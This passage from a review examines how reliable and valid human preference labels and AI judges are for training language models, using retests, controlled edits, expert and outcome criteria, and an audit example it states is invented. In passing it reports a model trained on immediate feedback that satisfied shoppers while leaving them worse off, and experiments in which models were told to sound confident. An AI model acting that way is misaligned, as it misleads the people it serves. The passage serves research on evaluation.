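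The app prompts had almost the same average rating, but more than a fifth of annotators rated them very differently. Individual changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so comparing averages would have missed them. The reactor prompts differed by 15 points on average, which suggests that many annotators reacted to the wording in the same way. If each annotator had seen only one version, this shared reaction would not have lowered their agreement. The reactor prompts may also not have been equivalent, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other asked how to maximise power output. In an extra survey, two of 15 people changed a score by at least 15 points between equivalent versions.

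### What changed when inconsistent annotators were removed

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent half reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues' filter grouped different prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than using repeated items. For each annotator, they divided the variance in ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of the same person's ratings. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

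This measure can penalise careful annotators. An annotator might rate two harmless prompts in a theme at 10 and three dangerous ones at 90, and do much the same in every other theme. Their ratings vary as much within themes as across them, so their ratio is about 1, although every rating is sensible and a retest might reproduce them all. A second annotator who gives every prompt in some themes a 90 and every prompt in the rest a 10 has a ratio of zero, so filtering would favour them over the first, even though their judgments are cruder.

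The paper's own statistics suggest that inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the annotator. In a model of the inconsistency ratio, 51% of the variance left after accounting for annotators' measured traits came from differences between themes and only 11% from differences between annotators. Age, politics and similar traits predicted very little. Most annotators' average ratios were below 1, so their ratings followed the themes to some extent.

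It is unclear how many verdicts the filter changed. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe sampling five annotators at a time. The majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they sampled only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they sampled only from the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts produce 18.6%, or report how many verdicts would flip if they removed half the annotators at random. A changed verdict is not necessarily better, because the stricter annotators may have been too strict. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

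### Weak preferences or none

A defender of current practice can reply that variable answers are still useful. In random-utility models such as Bradley–Terry, the value a person places on each option fluctuates around a fixed average. If an annotator chooses A over B 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives A a score ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. The same annotator would repeat a choice on only 62.5% of retests. A weak preference should therefore produce low retest consistency on a close pair, so low consistency there does not show that the annotator has no preference.

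Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences. They object that the model does not distinguish a weak preference from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that vary with features a model should not learn, such as wording or order.

Random answers should do less harm than this objection suggests, as random mistakes did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations. If 40% of annotators choose at random and the rest choose response A over response B 90% of the time, A still gets 74% of the votes, though its lead in a Bradley–Terry model falls from 2.2 points to about 1.0.

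The effect of a prompt's wording is harder to dismiss. Suppose annotators choose A 75% of the time under one phrasing and 25% under another. A model trained on an even mixture of the two learns that annotators are indifferent, which is wrong for both phrasings. If the dataset contains only one phrasing, the model learns a clear preference that would reverse under the other.

Statisticians can extend a random-utility model to include each annotator's habits, the order of the responses and the wording of the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these extensions but argue that different causes still need different remedies. Their argument is strongest when each annotator labels each pair only once, because no model can then separate lasting differences between annotators from wavering within each one. A Bradley–Terry model trained on one label from each person would give A the same 0.85-point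 lead with the split annotators as with the wavering ones.

Repeating some items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. If true retest consistency were 75%, 100 repeats per annotator would be enough to estimate each person's rate to within about nine percentage points, and all 500 together would be enough to estimate the group's rate to within about four.

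## Tests of validity that agreement cannot replace

Giving annotators the same items again can show that their answers are stable, but stable answers may still reflect length or tone instead of the quality the developer wants. The evidence that could settle this depends on how the developer plans to use the labels. The developer therefore begins a test of validity by stating what the label should measure, for whom, and for what decision.

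Suppose a developer wants to train a health assistant. Most users could prefer a response that gives the wrong dose, but that response would not be safer to act on. Showing that a response is safer therefore requires evidence about doses as well as about users.

The pairs must also contain the differences needed to test the claim. If no response in a dataset contains a factual error, the labels cannot show whether annotators care about accuracy. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express, and applies it to seven datasets.

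### Instructions and annotators

The most basic evidence of validity is that annotators can understand the question and are able to answer it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) examined 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three AI judges assessed the replies by answering 21 questions drawn from four rating schemes.

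Weighted kappa between experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, depending on the question. It was 0.77 for how much practical advice a reply gave, which is visible in the text, but only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences. When experts agree on one question but not on another, the second probably needs rewriting.

High agreement did not show that the questions measured different things. One scheme asked nine questions, including whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted and cared for. Its average kappa between experts was 0.60, the highest of the four schemes. But for eight of the nine questions, the other ratings predicted more than 90% of the variation in the answers. The experts seem to have agreed largely on one general impression, so a developer could not use the scheme to tell validation from acceptance.

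Annotators' descriptions of their own skills may be a poor guide to their suitability. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time and other crowdworkers 69.0%, while local students, for whom English was a second language, were right 80.8% of the time. A short test with known answers would have been more informative than the declaration.

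Longer instructions may not help either, because crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read complex guidelines, as Kumar and colleagues note. Some may have a chatbot do the task for them. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect these workers without knowing the right answers. Agreement would be a bad way to find them, since people who paste answers from the same chatbot will agree with each other.

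Poor instructions or unqualified annotators are evidence against the validity of preference labels, but clear instructions and qualified annotators don't guarantee it, because a qualified person who understands the question can still be swayed by a response's confident tone.

### Controlled edits

A more direct test changes one thing in a response and checks whether the verdict changes when it should. Chen and colleagues, who also showed how well form alone predicts some preference labels, developed this test for AI judges to see whether they notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence.

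Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. Reformatting the claim should not change the verdict on whether the study supports it, but replacing "one river basin" with "all river basins" should, as should replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves".

Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on an item x, and let T(x) be an edited version of the item. The test gives two scores:

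$$\text{invariance} = P\big[J(T(x)) = J(x)\big] \quad \text{for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P\big[J(T(x)) \neq J(x)\big] \quad \text{for edits that change the correct verdict}$$

A valid judge scores 1 on both invariance, the probability that it keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, and sensitivity, the probability that it changes its verdict after a meaningful one. Chen and colleagues prove that neither score limits the other. Because no edit is both harmless and meaningful, one can construct a judge with any combination of the two scores. A judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has the opposite scores. Averaging gives both of these useless judges 0.5, so researchers need to report the two scores separately.

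The proof is about which judges are possible, but in any one real judge, one score usually falls as the other rises. A judge that reacts only to large differences ignores more harmless edits but also misses more meaningful ones. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each for a graded score and set the cut-off themselves, so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

At these settings, the seven AI judges kept their verdict after almost all the harmless edits (average invariance 0.945), but changed it after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed it (average sensitivity 0.319). They detected 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim, 26.2% of those that strengthened one, and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

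A judge's consistency was a poor guide to its sensitivity. Llama 4 Scout agreed with its own earlier grades 97% of the time but detected only 9.3% of the meaningful edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with its own grades 41% of the time and detected the most edits, 56.1%. Seven judges are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer who chose between these two by consistency would have picked the one that detected fewer meaningful edits.

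The results apply to one construct, scientific overclaiming, and to judges that were mostly small or inexpensive models. Stronger models may do better. Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate affects broad and strong claims in opposite ways, but their results section lists these effects as not measured.

### Who decides when a verdict should change?

Chen and colleagues relied on human agreement to decide which edits change the correct verdict. Three annotators compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. They judged whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported, and average pairwise agreement was 85.2%. The researchers kept a type of edit only if agreement on it was at least 75%, and kept an individual edit only if the majority's answer matched its intended effect. This left 246 of 288 meaningful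 edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones.

The test is partly circular because it still relies on agreement among annotators. The researchers used that agreement to set the answer key, not as evidence that the AI judges were right. The annotators' answers also had to match a change that someone had made on purpose, which is a stronger requirement than agreeing with each other. However, the researchers dropped subtle but real changes that most annotators missed, so the test cannot reveal errors that people generally overlook.

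That weakness would matter more in a test of human annotators. If one group of crowdworkers decided which errors another group should notice, the test would leave out the errors that both groups miss. A developer can avoid this by making edits that are errors whether or not anyone notices them, such as doubling a dose listed in a medical reference or removing a line that a program needs to run.

Low agreement was useful in the study because it exposed faulty edits. Some of the supposedly harmless padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. The researchers filtered these phrases out, but the annotators still disagreed about whether extra detail changes what a sentence claims. Both types of edit that added length therefore failed the 75% agreement requirement. The invariance score of 0.945 covers only formatting, tone and word order, so it does not show that the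 judges ignored length, the surface cue that causes the most concern in preference labels. Yang and colleagues tested for length bias by adding harmless filler to responses, and measured a bias of 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 in the MiniMax models.

No published study appears to have measured both invariance and sensitivity for human preference labels. The closest experiments, which planted flaws in answers or gave models hidden instructions to sound confident, did not report the two scores together.

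A test on people would also need a baseline. Annotators who repeat their choices 80% of the time will change 20% of their verdicts even without an edit, so a sensitivity of 0.32 would mostly reflect their inconsistency. They might also notice the edit if they saw both versions. A better test would show the original to some annotators and the edited version to others, then compare how often each group chooses the response.

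Even good results would apply only to the qualities that someone edited. Annotators who notice a wrong date may still miss a flaw in a legal argument.

### Agreement between different methods

Two very different methods that give the same answer are less likely to share a mistake than two annotators who agree on the same task. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared two such methods using PRISM, an international dataset of conversations with language models. Participants first said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them, and later scored the responses they received. They analysed 29,347 scores from 1,396 people. If both methods capture the same preferences, people who care more about creativity should give higher scores to more creative responses.

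The result depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used features of the text, such as variety of vocabulary for creativity, people's stated priorities had no detectable relation to their scores on average. When they used other participants' impressions of each model, people favoured models that others saw as strong on the qualities they valued. The effect was modest, at 0.85 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers analysed all the measures together.

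The effect also depended on matching each priority with impressions of the same quality. In a separate analysis, it averaged 0.93 points when the researchers matched them and −0.06 when they deliberately mismatched them. Campbell and Fiske recommended this kind of comparison, because a general liking for some models would have affected both results.

The text features probably caused the first result. For example, the researchers measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, and this count was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a response was.

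Two methods can also agree because people make the same mistake in both. Participants saw longer responses as more factual, and length was the feature most strongly associated with scores in the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in length went with 5.56 more points. If people mistake length for factuality, a model that writes long responses will seem factual to them, and those who value factuality will score it highly even if its statements are false.

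An AI judge is a cheap second method, but its agreement with people is hard to interpret. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one person and two AI judges rated 160 pairs of texts for unequal treatment by gender or age. Their ratings correlated weakly to modestly, at 0.21 to 0.35. The researchers note that such a correlation does not establish that either the person or the AI judges measured fairness.

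### Experts and later outcomes

A criterion can reveal errors that people share, provided that the criterion does not share them too. It can also show where the errors are and which way they go, which reliability coefficients cannot. Zhu compared an AI judge's verdicts on science answers with known verdicts. The judge accepted 10.4% of absent claims but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite.

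Human annotators are often judged against a more careful human check, as when Jain and colleagues tested crowdworkers' fact-checking. If the crowdworkers and the more careful raters made the same error, it would have counted as correct. The test also concerned facts, and an annotator who checks facts well may still choose the less useful of two accurate responses.

A later outcome can be a better criterion because it does not depend on how a response looks. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people who used a chatbot to shop for a product that had to meet a given requirement, such as a certain screen resolution. Participants rated their satisfaction after the conversation, and again after those who had bought a product learned whether it met the requirement.

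Half of them used a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. The researchers scored the actual benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on feedback after an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
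| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for the two models, but one model left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with actual benefit only for the other model, although people answered the same question in the same way for both. A rating can therefore be valid for one model's responses and not for another's, so a developer who has validated labels on the current model should check their validity again after training on them.

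The shopping task was artificial, and a language model playing the customer supplied the training feedback. People gave satisfaction scores rather than choosing between responses. With about 100 people per model, a correlation may exist even though the study found no significant one. Outcomes can also mislead when they have other causes, as when a student receives excellent advice but still fails an exam.

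### Whether groups read the question alike

A further check is whether different groups of annotators understand the question in the same way. Suppose that annotators in group g score a response according to

$$\text{score} = a_g + b_g \times \text{quality} + \text{error}$$

The groups use the scale in the same way if they have the same a and b. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) describes this property, called measurement invariance, as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. For preference labels, a difference in a matters little, because a group that scores everything five points higher will still put the same response first. But groups with different values of b, such as those that give different weights to information and support, may choose different responses.

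Since retests cannot detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the question, or testing for differential item functioning. To run that test, researchers match people from different groups whose answers are similar overall, then look for items they still answer differently. The test requires several items for each quality and information about the annotators.

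*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies related methods to hate-speech labels. It compares language models with people using Rasch models, which place comments, questions and raters on a common scale, and examines whether the results hold when comments target different groups. No published study appears to have used such methods on a preference dataset to test whether different groups of annotators interpret "helpful" or "better" the same way.

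Groups may answer differently because their values differ, even if they read the question the same way, so the test should include some items whose answer is clear to anyone who reads the question as intended. Groups that share a reading could also all be wrong, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "thorough".

### An imagined audit of 10,000 pairs

No published audit appears to have combined all these checks on one preference dataset, so this example and its numbers are invented. A company has 10,000 pairs of responses to practical questions from the public. Two annotators labelled each pair and agreed 75% of the time. The company wants to train a reward model on the first annotator's labels, and takes each label to mean that the chosen response would leave an ordinary user better informed.

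*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit that first tests consistency, then tests whether measures relate to each other as expected and whether they distinguish cases that should differ. The company follows a similar order.

| Check | Subsample | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | 500 random pairs, sent back to the same annotators after two weeks | 95% give the same answer | 76% give the same answer |
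| Planted error | 200 pairs, with a serious factual error added to the chosen response | Its share of new votes falls from 75% to 25% | Its share falls from 75% to 70% |
| Padding | 200 pairs, with empty filler added to the rejected response | The chosen response keeps about 75% of new votes | Its share falls to 55% |
| Expert check | 300 random pairs, each judged by two experts with time and sources | Labels match the experts on 83% | Labels match the experts on 60% |
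| Reading of the question | 200 pairs, judged by annotators from two countries | The countries choose alike and explain "better" alike | They choose differently, but agree on which response is more accurate and which is warmer |

One new annotator sees the original version of each edited pair, and another sees the edited version. New annotators should choose the originally chosen response about 75% of the time, the rate at which two annotators agree. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on a change in this share is about nine points, so a fall from 75% to 70% could not be distinguished from no effect. The margin for the expert check is about four to six points.

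If all the results are reassuring, the company can reasonably train on the labels. At 75% agreement, equally accurate annotators can be right at most about 85% of the time, unless they make errors on the same items less often than chance would predict. An accuracy of 83% is therefore close to the best possible with single labels.

Suppose instead that the retest raises no concerns but the planted errors, padding and expert check all do. The company then finds that the labels match the experts' verdicts on 82% of the pairs where the experts chose the longer response and on 38% of those where the experts chose the shorter one. Annotators seem to be rewarding length and missing errors. Adding more annotators from the same pool would repeat the problem. The company could still use the labels to predict first impressions, but it should get its accuracy labels from fact-checkers.

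In another case, only the retest result is worrying. Retest consistency is 76% and agreement is 75%, so lasting differences between annotators account for only 4% of the variance, or (0.76 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75). Nearly all the disagreement comes from individual annotators answering inconsistently, so the company should collect more labels for each pair and has little reason to build personalised models.

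If only the last check is worrying, annotators in the two countries see the same qualities in the responses but weigh them differently when choosing the "better" one. The company should ask about accuracy and warmth separately, then decide how much each should count. The original agreement rate is 75% in all four cases.

### Cost, taste and experts who disagree

Expert judgments are the main expense of these checks, which are often criticized as too expensive. At 50 cents a label, the original 20,000 labels cost $10,000. The retests, edited pairs and comparison between countries need 1,700 more labels, which cost $850, plus the time to write 400 edits. If each expert judgment costs $10, checking 300 pairs twice costs $6,000. Checking only 100 pairs twice costs $2,000 and gives a margin of error of up to ten points, which is still small enough to distinguish 83% from 60%.

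Developers can also send experts the items where expert judgment is most useful. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and used people's majority vote for the other 280 of 1,918 sentences. Accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and less for people alone. An audit would still need a random sample of the confident verdicts, because some of them will be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows the minimum testing needed to improve the data.

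In matters of taste, no expert can establish that one of two competent poems is better, but a developer who claims only that people will like a poem can test that claim. The developer can ask readers a week later which poem they still prefer, or ask new readers from the same population to choose between the two. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found evidence of this kind about length. Participants whose feedback on earlier conversations had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they scored later ones, so their comments and scores reflected the same taste even though there was no correct length. None of these tests can support a claim that a poem is better in some sense beyond what readers like.

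Experts often disagree too. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement with each other on each question as the benchmark for everyone else. This is fairer than expecting the same kappa on every question. The AI judge did well by this standard, with a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.58 among the experts themselves. But the benchmark also measures agreement, so this result shows only that the AI judge can take the place of another expert, not that either is right.

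When experts disagree, the developer can look for more direct evidence. Several of Kumar's questions asked whether a reply would make someone feel understood or cared for, and the person who received the reply can answer that better than any expert. If two doctors disagree about whether a dose is dangerous, the developer can look for evidence from patients who took it. If there is none, recording both verdicts is more accurate than making the doctors agree on one.
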